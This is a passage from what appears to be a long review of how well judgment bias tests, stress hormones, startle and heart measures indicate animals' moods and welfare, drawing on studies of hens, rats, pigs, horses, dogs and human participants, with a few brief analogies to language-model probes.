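If R and C are both 1, a rat that puts p at 0.5 is undecided. A low mood might reduce p to 0.4, and the rat would hold back because 0.4 is less than 0.6. But a rat that still puts p at 0.5 would also hold back if it became less interested in food and R fell to 0.8, because 0.4 is less than 0.5. The training cues can help tell these two cases apart. After the positive tone, p is close to 1, so expectations have little room to shift, but a rat that cares less about food may still be slow to press. According to Brydges (2011), the rats in the original experiment differed in their responses to the positive tone and the ambiguous tones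 close to it, so they may have wanted the food less, which could also be a symptom of low mood but isn't pessimism.

In *Optimism, pessimism and judgement bias in animals*, Lagisz, Zidar and colleagues (2020) combined 459 results from 71 studies that used the test on 22 species, from bees to monkeys, excluding drug experiments. They measured each effect as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation within the groups, with a correction for small samples. A positive g means that animals in better conditions gave more optimistic responses. The pooled effect was 0.20 (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.37).

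A g of 0.20 is a small effect. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen animal from the better conditions is more optimistic than one from the worse conditions about 56% of the time, which is equivalent to a probe's AUROC of 0.56. A simple comparison of two groups would need about 390 animals in each to detect this effect four times out of five.

The results also varied a great deal. Chance differences between samples could not account for about 76% of the variation between them (a statistic called I²), and some studies found the opposite of what they predicted. This may be partly because mood should mainly affect responses to ambiguous cues. The average effect was 0.25 at the middle cue and 0.30 at the cue nearer the negative end, but only 0.06 at the positive training cue. When Lagisz and colleagues kept only the largest effect in the expected direction from each comparison,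 the average rose to about 0.6. But selecting results this way would produce a positive average even if mood had no effect, so 0.6 is better read as an upper limit.

Tasks with two active responses gave larger effects (0.43) than tasks in which the animal had to withhold a response (0.15), which fits the worry about restraint. Effects were also larger in studies of males than in studies of females, but task type, cue type, reward and sex together explained only about 7% of the variation.

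The treatments themselves may also explain some of the variation. Lagisz and colleagues had no ground truth for mood, so they classified conditions as better or worse, relying first on the original researchers' predictions. If a treatment did not affect the animals' mood, the study still counted against the test. The team acknowledges that many treatments were mild and that some may not have affected mood.

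### Hens in better housing

Ross, Garland and colleagues (2019), in *Welfare-improving enrichments greatly reduce hens’ startle responses*, checked their treatment more carefully than most researchers do. They kept some hens in plain 1.5-square-meter pens with a perch, a nest box and wood shavings, and others in enriched 9-square-meter pens with platforms, several perches, and sand and peat for dustbathing. Each enriched pen opened onto a copy of a plain pen, so the hens there could choose between the two. After adjusting for floor area, the researchers found that these hens typically spent only about 5% of their time in the plain copy.

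The 24 test hens were the 12 most exploratory and the 12 least exploratory birds from a group of 96. The exploratory birds crossed more of an empty arena and were quicker to approach a bucket and a traffic cone. Earlier work on pigs had suggested that the effect of mood on judgment depends on personality.

For the judgment bias test, the hens learned that flipping a white lid uncovered a mealworm and flipping a dark gray lid triggered a puff of air to the face. The ambiguous lids came in three paler shades of gray. During testing, the researchers fixed a mealworm to the underside of every unrewarded lid so that the hens could not identify the rewarded lids by smell.

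They also measured startle, an involuntary jerk of the body within a fraction of a second of a sudden event. In people and other mammals, startle tends to be stronger in fear and anxiety and is often weaker in pleasant states. Each hen stood in a dark chamber on a plate that recorded force, and after 30 seconds two camera flashes went off.

The hens took both tests after about five weeks in their pens. The researchers then moved each hen to the other kind of pen and repeated the tests within 12 days. One hen was put down after an unrelated injury, which left 23.

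| | Enriched pen | Plain pen |
|---|---|---|
| Startle before the swap, exploratory hens | 2.7 newtons | 56.8 newtons |
| Startle before the swap, non-exploratory hens | 1.1 newtons | 10.6 newtons |
| Startle after the swap, all hens | −0.3 newtons | 15.3 newtons |
| Ambiguous lids flipped, exploratory hens | 81% | 66% |

(The startle figures are averages adjusted for body weight and other factors, which is how one of them can fall below zero.)

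Startle was far weaker in enriched pens, although the difference among non-exploratory hens before the swap was not statistically significant (p = 0.087). After the swap, the pattern followed the hens' current housing, which is evidence against a lasting effect of their earlier housing. If growing up in a plain pen had permanently changed the hens' sensitivity to light, for example, their startle should not have changed within two weeks of a move.

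The judgment bias results were weaker. Exploratory hens flipped more ambiguous lids when they lived in enriched pens, as predicted. Non-exploratory hens showed a small, non-significant difference in the opposite direction. From the first round of tests, Ross and colleagues estimated that a simple comparison of the two kinds of housing would need 5 hens per group using startle and 164 using judgment bias. Startle took about four minutes per hen, while judgment bias took more than six hours, including training. The estimate of 5 comes from a small experiment and may be too low, but the gap between the two measures is very large.

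Finally, the two measures did not vary together. Hens that flipped more ambiguous lids were no less easily startled (p = 0.73).

### Which assumption a failed test refutes

The prediction that hens in enriched pens would flip more lids assumes that the pens improved the hens' mood, that mood affects how hens judge ambiguous things, and that flipping a lid reflects such a judgment. A failed prediction doesn't show which assumption is wrong.

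When a treatment doesn't change an indicator, researchers can always say that the treatment failed to change the animals' state. Deakin and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which hens from basic and enriched pens responded similarly to ambiguous locations, and they suggest that the change in housing may have been too small to affect how the birds felt. They may be right, but that explanation needs separate evidence. If researchers concluded from every failure that the animals' mood hadn't changed, no result could ever count against the test.

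In the experiment by Ross and colleagues, the hens clearly preferred the enriched pens, and the same birds startled much less when they lived there. The simplest explanation is that housing changed their mood and the judgment bias test mostly failed to detect the change.

That reading relies on startle to assess the other test, though, and startle was itself being tested. This was the first evidence that mood affects startle in birds. In people, disgust and insomnia often fail to strengthen the reflex, and expecting a reward can strengthen it. Rats with a fever startle less than healthy ones, although fever presumably feels bad. Ross and colleagues suggest that startle may partly reflect how ready the body is for action. The enriched pens also offered more variety as well as more comfort, and a hen that sees varied things all day might be less disturbed by a flash without being any happier.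 Ross and colleagues want researchers to test how isolation, injury, sickness and sudden rewards affect startle, which would help to separate the effects of mood from those of variety.

The missing relationship between startle and lid-flipping is weaker evidence than it looks against the idea that both measure mood. The researchers included housing in their statistical model, so they tested whether, among hens in the same kind of pen, the more optimistic ones startled less. If hens in the same kind of pen had similar moods, even two good measures of mood would correlate only weakly among them. With only 23 hens, a single round of testing would also miss a true correlation of 0.4 about half the time.

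The tests may also have changed the mood they were meant to measure. By the end of training, a hen that chose correctly in the lid task got only mealworms, while the startle test put it in a dark, unfamiliar box and then set off a flash. Ross and colleagues propose making the two experiences more alike, for example by feeding hens mealworms in the startle chamber.

Sometimes a treatment changes an animal's state in a way the researchers didn't intend. To test whether a good mood spreads, Adriaense and colleagues showed one marmoset a bowl of banana while a second marmoset, which couldn't see the food, watched the first. The watching animals did not become more optimistic on a judgment bias test, and instead behaved in ways that suggested competition. If they were preparing to compete for food, the test may have been working correctly when it showed no optimism.

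Successful tests depend on the same assumptions. Deakin and colleagues tested eight hens at about 20 and 29 °C, and the hens were more likely to peck at the middle cue at the higher temperature. This supports the test only if warmth made the hens feel better. The main evidence for that was a study in which broilers, chickens bred for meat, preferred 40 °C to 15–20 °C. Deakin and colleagues did not let their own hens choose between temperatures.

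### Drugs with known effects on people

Drugs can also change an animal's state. Researchers have reason to believe the drugs worked because of what people report after taking them and because many brain receptors are similar across species. If such drugs shift a measure in the expected direction, researchers say the measure has predictive validity.

The elevated plus maze, a well-known example, is a raised platform in the shape of a plus sign, with two open arms and two enclosed by walls. Rodents like to explore but avoid exposed places, so the time they spend in the open arms reflects how they weigh exploration against safety. Many drugs that reduce anxiety in people make rodents spend more time in the open arms.

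In *Pharmacological manipulations of judgement bias*, Neville, Nakagawa and colleagues (2020) point out that several antidepressants relieve generalized anxiety disorder in people but don't consistently lead rodents to enter the open arms of a maze more often. Either these drugs don't relieve anxiety in rodents, or the maze test detects an effect that only some anti-anxiety drugs have.

In the forced swim test, researchers put a rodent in a container of water that it cannot climb out of and time how long it takes to stop struggling. They have traditionally interpreted floating as helplessness, and antidepressants usually delay it. But critics argue that the animal has learned that struggling is useless, in which case floating is a sensible response and weak evidence of despair. A drug could delay floating by interfering with that learning.

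The sucrose preference test is meant to measure the capacity for pleasure. Researchers offer an animal plain water and sugar water, and treat a weak preference for the sugar water as a sign of depression, though body weight also affects how much an animal drinks. Antidepressants strengthen the preference, so the test passes the pharmacological check. Yet people with depression like sugar water as much as anyone else. The test may therefore be useful for finding antidepressants without measuring anything that depressed people lack.

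A less obvious weakness is that some of the drugs used to validate animal tests may have reached patients partly because rodents responded to them in the same tests or similar ones. Developers of treatments for mood disorders have relied heavily on such tests. Human trials provide a separate check that the drugs work, but the choice of drugs is not fully independent of the measures they validate.

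### What drugs do to judgment bias

Neville and colleagues applied the pharmacological check to judgment bias. They combined 557 results from 20 studies of 27 drugs in rats, pigs, sheep, chickens and dogs. Three quarters of the results came from rats. The treatments included antidepressants and corticosterone, which one team gave to chickens. The researchers predicted whether each drug would make the animals more or less optimistic, based mainly on the original studies' hypotheses and the drug's known effects on people.

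| Results included | Average effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All drugs, all cues | 0.24 | −0.05 to 0.53 |
| All drugs, only the ambiguous cue with the largest effect | 0.39 | 0.02 to 0.77 |
| Without adrenergic drugs, all cues | 0.40 | 0.06 to 0.74 |
| Without adrenergic drugs, only the ambiguous cue with the largest effect | 0.52 | 0.12 to 0.92 |

Overall, the drugs had no statistically significant effect, and the results varied even more than in the housing and stress studies, with an I² of about 90%. The average effect across all cues became significant only after Neville and colleagues removed three studies of drugs that act on the adrenaline and noradrenaline systems. Two of these studies used reboxetine, an antidepressant, and one used clonidine, which doctors sometimes prescribe for anxiety. Both drugs were expected to make the animals more optimistic, but on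 average they made the animals less optimistic.

There are two plausible explanations. The first is that a single dose makes an animal feel worse. Noradrenaline rises during stress, anxiety and depression are known side effects of both drugs, and some rodents have shown signs of anxiety after similar drugs. Another study in the analysis gave rats reboxetine with corticosterone to produce a stress-like state. The second explanation is sedation. The animals were also slow to respond to the positive training cue, where they had no reason for pessimism, and response times make sedation hard to distinguish from low mood.

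Neville and colleagues say that they decided on the exclusion after seeing the results. Their reasons are good, but they looked for them because the drugs' effects had contradicted the predictions. A researcher who questioned only the drugs with unexpected effects could make almost any measure look valid. It would be more convincing to set the predictions for each dose beforehand, using what people report after a single dose rather than after weeks of treatment. In the same data, for example, phencyclidine counts as mood-improving in a study that gave rats a single dose, but as mood-worsening in one that tested rats after a course of it had ended.

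Drugs expected to worsen mood had larger effects than drugs expected to improve it, by about 0.75. Being injected, isolated and threatened with punishment may already be unpleasant, which would add to the effect of drugs that worsen mood and counteract drugs that improve it. Alternatively, animals in the control group may already have been responding about as fast as they could, so drugs that improved mood could not make them much faster. Larger differences in dose also went with smaller effects, the opposite of what one would expect. Higher doses may cause nausea, drowsiness or loss of appetite, all of which interfere with a task that an animal performs for food. Neville and colleagues recommend recording activity and food intake alongside the test.

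Even if every drug had shifted judgment bias as predicted, a change in feeling might not have caused the shift. A drug might act directly on the brain systems that weigh rewards and risks, without changing how the animal feels. (Steering, the counterpart of drugs in language models, raises the same question about a model's intent.) Neville and colleagues accept this and conclude only that judgment bias can indicate a brain state that goes with better or worse moods in people, not that it measures an animal's mood.

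### Giving the test to people

People can say how they feel, so several research groups have given them the judgment bias test used with animals. This approach, called back-translation, is not possible for the forced swim test, which has no clear human equivalent.

Aylward, Hales and colleagues (2019), in *Translating a rodent measure of negative bias into humans*, closely copied a rat experiment. Participants heard a high and a low tone and learned which key to press for each. A correct answer earned £4 for one tone and £1 for the other. The researchers then added a tone halfway between the two. People with symptoms of a mood or anxiety disorder pressed the £4 key for 42% of the middle tones, compared with 53% for people without symptoms. Both groups identified the high and low tones correctly more than 93% of the time, so hearing did not explain the difference.

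The percentages are informative only when compared with each other. Each key was correct for half of the middle tones, so pressing the £4 key was worth £2 on average and pressing the other key was worth 50p. Anyone playing only for money should have pressed the £4 key every time. But the instructions were to choose the closest tone, and most people seem to have tried to do that, so a score of 53% doesn't mean that the healthy group was slightly optimistic.

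In a second experiment, the researchers told healthy participants that they might get an unpleasant electric shock at any moment. This did not significantly change their choices (p = 0.06). The rats had shown a similar pattern, becoming more pessimistic after prolonged stress or an anxiety-inducing drug but not after brief restraint. The test may therefore be better at detecting a lasting mood than a passing fear. *Ambiguity Processing Bias Induced by Depressed Mood Is Associated with Diminished Pleasantness* reports that participants made to feel sad, like others whose mood was already low, took the middle tone as a sign of punishment more often than a neutral group did. This suggests that mood plays a causal role.

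The largest of these studies gives a better idea of how strong the relationship is. Davidson, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Negative Affect and Dispositional Pessimism on Decision-Making Under Ambiguity*, published their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance and tested 516 adults online. Participants judged whether a striped patch leaned left or right, with £4 at stake for one direction and £1 for the other. Some patches were too close to upright to tell. People who reported more anxiety and depression over the previous two weeks gave fewer optimistic answers. Most people who scored high on anxiety also scored high on depression, so the researchers couldn't tell which mattered.

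They had chosen their sample size based on an earlier study, in which optimistic answers correlated with depression scores at −0.13. A correlation of that size accounts for less than 2% of the variation between people. So even in humans, where researchers can check the test against reports, it may show that one group feels worse than another but is almost no use for judging how an individual feels. Davidson and colleagues also found no clear link between the answers and a questionnaire on pessimism as a personality trait. Someone who gives a response labelled "pessimistic" in this task need not be a pessimist.

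Applying these findings to a hen or a rat requires assuming that mood affects judgment in other species as it does in people. The tasks also differ in ways that could matter. As *A Review of Translational Behavioral Assays in Depression Research* notes, people play for money and rodents for food, and hunger directly affects only the appeal of food. People also learn the rules from a page of instructions, whereas the hens needed weeks of training with mealworms and puffs of air.

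Some evidence also suggests that similar choices can come about in different ways. Researchers have analyzed both the human and the rat results with a drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as evidence gradually building up until it reaches one of two thresholds. Aylward and colleagues found that evidence for the high-reward answer built up more slowly in people with symptoms. In rats under prolonged stress, the thresholds were further apart, so the animals needed more evidence before making any choice. Rats given the anxiety-inducing drug showed both changes. All three groups look pessimistic if researchers count only which lever or key they pressed.

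The range of species that show the bias can support opposite conclusions. Bees that become more "pessimistic" after bad treatment may have moods. Or lowering expectations after a run of bad events may be so useful for making decisions that many animals do it, whether or not they feel anything. Human reports show that the bias and the feeling occur together in people, but they can't show whether bees have one without the other.

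## What stress hormones and heart measures show

Much of the appeal of glucocorticoids is that a laboratory needs only a sample to measure them, whereas the judgment bias test requires hours of training and gives noisy results. The main glucocorticoid is cortisol in pigs, horses, dogs and people, and corticosterone in rats, mice and birds.

### From the brain to the bloodstream

When an animal meets a threat, its nerves and adrenal glands release noradrenaline and adrenaline within seconds, and its heart speeds up. *Glucocorticoids and Their Receptor Isoforms* (2023) describes a slower chain of hormones that also starts. Neurons in the hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, release corticotropin-releasing hormone (CRH), which makes the pituitary gland just below release adrenocorticotropic hormone (ACTH) into the blood. ACTH makes the outer layer of the adrenal glands produce glucocorticoids.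 These suppress further release of CRH and ACTH, so hormone levels normally fall once the threat has passed.

The whole sequence takes minutes. It also runs when nothing is wrong, because animals need glucocorticoids to regulate blood sugar and immunity, among other things. In many mammals, glucocorticoid levels peak around early morning and fall through the day. Pawluski, Jego and colleagues (2017), in *Low plasma cortisol and fecal cortisol metabolite measures*, found that riding-school horses averaged 28.5 nanograms of cortisol per milliliter of plasma between 8 and 9 in the morning, and 12.6 between 6 and 7 in the evening, after a day's rest. A researcher who sampled one stable in the morning and another in the evening could easily mistake the effect of time of day for a difference in welfare. In pigs, according to Kovács, Orbán and colleagues (2026), in *Cortisol in Saliva, Urine, Feces,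 and Hair*, changing the sampling time by one or two hours can matter as much as the treatment under study.

Different samples cover different periods:

| Sample | Period it reflects | Main complication |
|---|---|---|
| Blood | The moment of sampling | Catching the animal raises the level |
| Saliva | The preceding minutes | Handling and time of day still matter |
| Urine | The time since the animal last urinated | Drinking dilutes it |
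| Feces | A period of gut passage, roughly a day earlier in horses and pigs | It contains breakdown products, which differ between species |
| Hair | Possibly weeks to months | Dirt, washing and growth rate affect the result |
| Feathers | The weeks in which the feather grew | A full-grown feather takes up no more hormone from the blood |

The period that hair cortisol reflects is the least certain. In one experiment that Kovács and colleagues review, researchers gave young female pigs 14 injections of ACTH over four weeks, which should have kept their cortisol high. The cortisol in their hair did not rise, although it rose clearly in cattle given the same treatment. Low cortisol in a pig's hair is therefore poor evidence that the pig had little stress over the past month.

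### Why glucocorticoids became the standard marker

All vertebrates have a stress response, and very different problems can trigger it, so the same test can be used for a crowded pen, a rough journey or an infected wound. *Zoo Animal Welfare Assessment* (2023) adds that glucocorticoids can cause poor welfare as well as result from it, since prolonged high levels can weaken immunity. A hormone concentration also seems more objective than an observer's opinion of a hen's posture.

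Tiemann, Fijn and colleagues (2023), in *Glucocorticoids in relation to behavior, morphology, and physiology as proxy indicators*, collected 517 experiments on treatments meant to affect animals' welfare. Glucocorticoids changed consistently in 38% of them, gave mixed results in 23% and did not change significantly in 39%. Among the 148 experiments in which researchers expected the treatment to make welfare worse, 34% found no effect. Some of those treatments may have been too mild to matter, but researchers can't rely on glucocorticoids to respond.

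Hans Selye, who founded the study of stress, warned against equating stress with the release of adrenal hormones, according to *Neurocognitive effects of stress* (2023). In *Glucocorticoids and “Stress” Are Not Synonymous* (2019), MacDougall-Shackleton, Bonier and colleagues object even to the phrase "stress hormone", because responding to stressors is not the primary function of glucocorticoids.

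### Pleasant experiences can raise them

Leuner, Glasper and Gould (2010), in *Sexual Experience Promotes Adult Neurogenesis in the Hippocampus*, put male rats with a sexually receptive female and measured their corticosterone 30 minutes after mating began. It was well above the level in undisturbed rats (p < 0.005, with four to eight rats per group). Although raised corticosterone is usually read as a sign of distress, a single session also increased the number of new cells in the hippocampus, a brain region where unpleasant stress usually suppresses them. After 28 daily sessions, rats were quicker to eat in an unfamiliar place, a sign of lower anxiety, though they spent no more time than other rats in the open arms of a raised maze.

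Running raises glucocorticoids too, and rats will press a bar to get access to a running wheel. *Validation of complementary non-invasive tools for stress assessment in spotted paca* (2023) cites similar results for play in white-lipped peccaries, which are piglike animals, and for exploration in laying hens. In both cases the animals lived in enriched surroundings and had more glucocorticoid breakdown products in their feces. Even waiting for a meal can matter. Kovács and colleagues recommend collecting pigs' urine before the morning feed, because eating changes adrenal activity and so does anticipating food on a restricted diet. (A hungry pig's anticipation may of course be partly frustration.)

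These results suggest that glucocorticoids follow arousal, but in one study of dogs, cortisol separated bad experiences from good ones. In *Evaluation of indicators of acute emotional states in dogs*, Flint, Weller and colleagues (2024) gave 60 dogs six ten-minute experiences and took blood within five minutes of the end of each. Cortisol was no higher after an exciting game with toys than after calm petting (p = 0.32). It was higher after a car journey than after the game, and higher after the dog had been left alone than after petting.

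Familiarity may be part of the explanation. The dogs knew their handlers and their toys, and in the rats, the rise also disappeared with practice. After 14 days of daily access to a female, their corticosterone no longer differed significantly from that of undisturbed rats (p = 0.30). Whatever the reason, a high reading can accompany a good experience, so a researcher who doesn't know what the animal was doing can't tell from the reading whether the experience was good or bad.

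### Bad conditions can lower them

Cortisol can also be lower in animals under prolonged stress. Pawluski and colleagues examined 59 horses from three riding centers in Brittany for four signs of poor welfare: ears that pointed backward in most observations, severe spinal problems, anemia, and an abnormal level of neutrophils (a type of white blood cell). The 13 horses with at least three signs had less cortisol in their evening blood (p = 0.001) and fewer cortisol breakdown products in their feces (p = 0.03) than the 17 horses with one sign or none. Morning blood cortisol did not differ between the groups.

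Using cortisol as a measure of suffering would have ranked these two groups in the wrong order. However, the researchers did not assign horses to good or bad conditions, and illness might lower cortisol even without stress. The four signs also need validation. Still, the finding fits reports of low glucocorticoids in isolated calves, severely lame sheep and people with chronic back pain.

Other animals under chronic stress have had high or normal cortisol levels. Pawluski and colleagues mention an experiment in which pigs received unpredictable, inescapable electric shocks for a month. Their cortisol ended up similar to that of pigs that weren't shocked, although their behavior suggested that the shocks still distressed them.

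*Beyond Glucocorticoids* (2020) sets out one possible explanation, in which the system overreacts at first and later produces too little cortisol. If so, an animal's cortisol must pass through the normal range as it falls. A normal reading could then come from a contented animal or from one stressed for months, and a more accurate assay would not help distinguish them.

Hormone levels can also fail to reflect what makes an experience bad. In *Coping with stress produces differential systemic and brain corticosterone patterns* (2026), rats received tail shocks that they either could or could not control. Controllable and uncontrollable shocks have markedly different effects on male rats' behavior and brain chemistry, but the males' corticosterone rose equally in both conditions. In females, it rose more when they had no control.

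Which of two stressors raises corticosterone more can depend on an animal's sex. In *(3α,5α)3-Hydroxypregnan-20-one (3α,5α-THP) Regulation of the HPA Axis* (2022), restraint raised corticosterone by 595% in male rats and a forced swim raised it by 266%. In females, restraint raised it by 295% and the swim by 321%. If corticosterone measured how bad an experience was, restraint would be far worse than swimming for males and slightly better for females. That is possible, but the hormone readings don't support it over the simpler explanation that the two sexes' adrenal systems respond differently.

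### Taking the sample changes the result

Farmers sometimes hold a pig still with a nose snare, a loop around its upper jaw. In an experiment that Kovács and colleagues describe, five minutes in a snare raised the cortisol in six pigs' blood by 124% and in their saliva by 236%. Sampling saliva instead of blood avoids the needle, but catching the animal still affects its cortisol.

In a small validation study, researchers injected four young female pigs with a synthetic form of ACTH and two others with salt water. Salivary cortisol rose by a median of 1,100% in the pigs given ACTH, as expected, but it also rose by 400% in the pigs given only salt water. Without this control group, the researchers would have credited the drug with the whole increase.

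Sampling quickly can reduce the problem. Pawluski and colleagues took each horse's blood within a minute of opening its box, before its cortisol had time to respond. For pigs, researchers can collect saliva from a cotton rope hung up for the animals to chew. The pigs seem to enjoy this, but a shared rope gives one reading for the whole pen rather than one for each pig.

### Chickens that ate corticosterone

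The evidence so far concerns what raises or lowers the hormone. In *Elevated levels of the stress hormone, corticosterone, cause ‘pessimistic’ judgment bias*, Iyasere, Beard and colleagues (2017) studied what the hormone does to the animal by feeding corticosterone to broiler chickens.

The researchers first taught the birds that a paper cone on one side of an arena hid mealworms, and that a cone on the other side gave a puff of air when moved. They randomly assigned 14 trained birds to two groups of seven. Twice a day for a week, one group ate mealworms injected with corticosterone and the other ate mealworms injected only with the solvent. Giving the hormone in food avoided the stress of injecting the birds. From the third day, the researchers placed empty cones at three points between the trained locations and timed how long each bird took to approach, up to a limit of 60 seconds.

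The birds on corticosterone were slower mainly at the point nearest the air puff, and the difference between the groups grew significantly as the cone moved toward that side (p = 0.008). This suggests a stronger expectation of punishment rather than a loss of interest in mealworms.

That interpretation is plausible but uncertain, because the treated birds were also about seven seconds slower on average at both of the *trained* locations. The difference was not significant (p = 0.18), but with seven birds in each group, a general slowing would be easy to miss. Iyasere and colleagues adjusted for each bird's usual speed, which reduces this concern.

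The researchers did not measure corticosterone in the blood, so they judged from the birds' organs whether the treatment had worked. Treated birds had heavier livers and lighter spleens, both known effects of prolonged high corticosterone. Birds with smaller spleens for their weight were also more pessimistic (a correlation of −0.57), and spleen size predicted behavior better than treatment group did, perhaps because some birds absorbed more of the hormone than others.

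Because the birds were randomly assigned to receive the hormone or not, the experiment is good evidence that corticosterone can cause a change in how chickens respond to an ambiguous cue. It does not establish whether the birds felt worse. Iyasere and colleagues point out that people who take a single dose of the hormone generally report no change in mood. Repeated doses might affect people differently, but, as with other drugs that shift judgment bias, a change in behavior does not necessarily mean a change in feeling.

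The dose also matters. The birds received the hormone in two large surges a day. According to one theory, low doses act mainly through a different type of receptor and have beneficial effects, so Iyasere and colleagues predict that a smaller dose would make chickens more optimistic. If they are right, measures that add up exposure over time have a further weakness, because the same total in a hair or fecal sample could come from many small, harmless releases or a few large, harmful ones.

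The experiment also doesn't justify inferring a bad mood from high corticosterone, since mating raises the hormone too. Natural differences in corticosterone also predict pessimism poorly. *Developmental history and stress responsiveness are related to response inhibition* (2018) reports a correlation of −0.14 between starlings' baseline corticosterone and their pessimism, which is indistinguishable from zero and, if anything, opposite to the expected direction.

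### Heart rate, heart rate variability and surface temperature

Heart measures respond faster than hormones. Two sets of nerves control the heart: sympathetic nerves speed it up, and parasympathetic nerves, mainly the vagus, slow it down. Heart rate reflects the balance between them. Because the vagus can change the heart's timing from one beat to the next, researchers use heart rate variability to estimate its influence. A common measure is the root mean square of successive differences:

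RMSSD = √(average of the squared differences between neighboring intervals)

If four successive intervals between a dog's heartbeats last 600, 640, 610 and 650 milliseconds, the differences between them are 40, −30 and 40. The squares of these differences average about 1,367, and the square root of that average, called the RMSSD, is about 37 milliseconds. If the intervals were all equal, the RMSSD would be zero. Researchers often take a high value as a sign of calm.

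Surface temperature depends on the same nerves. When an animal is aroused, sympathetic nerves narrow the blood vessels near its skin, so parts such as the nose and ears cool. A thermal camera can record this from a distance.

Flint and colleagues recorded all three measures in their dogs. Heart rate was highest during the game with toys, even compared with the car (p < 0.001), and it did not differ between dogs that were being petted and dogs left alone. It therefore distinguished exciting experiences from quiet ones but did not show whether the dog liked them. The dogs also moved far more during the game than in the car, and exercise raises heart rate whatever the animal feels. Even chewing raised it, as dogs with a long-lasting chew had higher heart rates than dogs that were being petted.

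Heart rate variability did differ between the two quiet situations, and was higher in dogs left alone than in dogs being petted (p = 0.001). This complicates interpreting high variability as a sign of calm contentment, since that interpretation would suggest that the dogs preferred being alone.

The dogs' noses were cooler after the car journey than after being left alone, and warmer after the game than after petting. Unpleasant arousal may have cooled the nose and pleasant arousal warmed it, but the warming could also have come from exercise, since the game was the most energetic activity and muscles produce heat. The weather outside also affected nose temperature, although the researchers kept the test areas at 16 to 20 °C. *Exploratory Investigation of Infrared Thermography for Measuring Gorilla Emotional Responses* (2019) concludes that thermal images, like glucocorticoids, reflect arousal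 but do not show whether it is pleasant.

The dog experiment also counts against the antibody immunoglobulin A as a marker of valence, a possibility raised by the comparison of voluntary and forced exercise. In the dogs' saliva, it changed with arousal (p < 0.001) but not with valence (p = 0.90).

Trained observers who watched videos of the dogs judged that only 46% of those left alone were in the quiet, unhappy state the experiment was meant to produce. They saw the intended state in 97% of dogs for the game and 67% for the car. Comparisons involving solitude are therefore less reliable than those between the game and the car.

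### The case for keeping hormones

Defenders of hormone measures accept most of these criticisms but argue that the criticisms apply to careless use. Kovács and colleagues want researchers to sample at a fixed time of day, choose a sample that covers the right period, and record each animal's age, health and reproductive stage. They also favor comparing an animal with its own baseline. Among pigs in the same physiological stage, the standard deviation of cortisol can be about half the average, so two healthy animals may have very different levels.

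With these precautions, the tests can track adrenal activity well. In one study, researchers gave ten catheterized pregnant sows dexamethasone, which suppresses cortisol release. The cortisol in their urine, corrected for dilution, fell from 13.0 to 2.6 units. When the sows received CRH, it rose from 1.7 to 30.0. Checking that a measure both falls and rises as expected is a stricter test than checking only that it rises.

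Such a measure is useful when researchers already know that an event is unpleasant. For example, they might test pigs' saliva to see which of two ways of loading them onto a truck causes the larger response, and how long that response lasts. They can also use it to identify which of many farms deserves a closer look. Kovács and colleagues call this comparative monitoring and don't regard cortisol as a diagnosis of poor welfare.

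They also recommend measuring other things alongside it. Haptoglobin, a protein that rises with inflammation, can help distinguish illness from the effects of a stressful pen, and cameras can record what the pigs were doing during the period a sample covers. Adding more hormones would not be enough, because several arousal markers together still measure only arousal. In *Salivary Cortisol, but Not Oxytocin, Varies With Social Challenges in Domestic Pigs* (2022), also measuring oxytocin, a hormone involved in social bonding, did not reveal whether the pigs' emotions were good or bad.

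This is a reasonable defense of hormones as a supporting measure, but the main objection stands because the evidence that an experience was unpleasant still has to come from elsewhere, usually behavior. Hormone levels then add information about the size and timing of the body's response. Tiemann and colleagues reach much the same view. Experiments need to test whether the different measures agree when taken from the same animals.

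### A precise reading of the wrong variable

Inferring an animal's feelings from a laboratory result takes two steps, and either can fail. The first is to infer the hormone level from the result. Most laboratories measure cortisol with antibodies, which may also bind to other substances. Kovács and colleagues describe a comparison of two antibody tests on the same hair samples from six species of mammal. One test gave readings 2.3 to 12 times as high as the other, and up to 70% of its signal came from compounds that were not glucocorticoids. Repeating that test would not have revealed the error, because it would have given similar numbers each time.

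Chemists can find and correct this kind of error with a reference method that separates the compounds and identifies them by mass. No such method exists for the second inference, from the hormone to the feeling. The test that Pawluski and colleagues used on their horses' blood varied by only 1.37% when repeated, but that precision did not help determine whether low cortisol meant a contented horse or an exhausted one. Larger samples and better assays reduce uncertainty about adrenal activity but not about welfare, just as more data would not fix a probe that had learned to track something that tends to accompany lying instead of lying itself.

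## Studies that measure several markers in the same animals

Two indicators can agree in two ways. A treatment may change both, or the animals that score badly on one may also score badly on the other. Someone comparing two barns relies on the first kind of agreement, while a vet deciding which hen to treat relies on the second. One kind doesn't guarantee the other. In a study by Ross and colleagues, hens startled more in plain pens, and some were also more pessimistic there, but the most easily startled hens were not the most pessimistic.

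### What 517 experiments reported

Tiemann and colleagues asked whether glucocorticoids change when other indicators do. Their search in June 2020 found 2,428 separate records, and they kept 509 studies containing 517 experiments. In each experiment, researchers applied a treatment meant to affect welfare, followed the animals for at least 24 hours, and measured glucocorticoids along with behavior, physical condition or some other aspect of physiology. About half of the experiments were on pigs, cows, chickens and sheep.

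For each kind of measure, the reviewers recorded whether the treatment changed it consistently, gave mixed results (for example, some behaviors changed and others did not), or had no significant effect. The table's results for each kind of measure leave out experiments that did not include it.

| Measure | Experiments | Consistent effect | Mixed results | No significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
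| Glucocorticoids | 517 | 38% | 23% | 39% |
| Behavior | 421 | 26% | 58% | 16% |
| Other physiology | 378 | 21% | 50% | 30% |

Behavior looks more responsive than hormones, but the comparison favors behavior because researchers often record many behaviors, and a single significant change among them is enough for a mixed result. If a treatment does nothing and researchers test ten unrelated behaviors at the usual 5% threshold, they have about a 40% chance of finding at least one significant change.

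The review can't show how often the indicators agree. It is a mapping review, which describes what research exists without estimating the size of any effect. It reports separate totals for hormones and behavior, which don't show how often both changed in the same experiment. The reviewers also counted any significant change, whether up or down.

They also warn against vote counting, which means counting significant and non-significant results as if each were a vote. Suppose a barren pen always raises corticosterone and always reduces foraging, and each experiment has a 50% chance of detecting each change. If the misses are independent, the hormone and behavior results will agree in only half of the experiments, even though the pen affected both every time.

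### Sixty hens in good and poor pens

In *Assessing animal welfare* (2022), Elizabeth Paul and colleagues studied 60 laying hens to see whether preferences, judgment bias and many other measures gave consistent results about how well each hen was doing. (The paper shares its main title with the one by Sandøe and Simonsen.) They compare this approach to a walker finding her position by taking compass bearings on three landmarks. The lines cross where she is standing if the bearings are accurate, but mark out only a rough area if they aren't.

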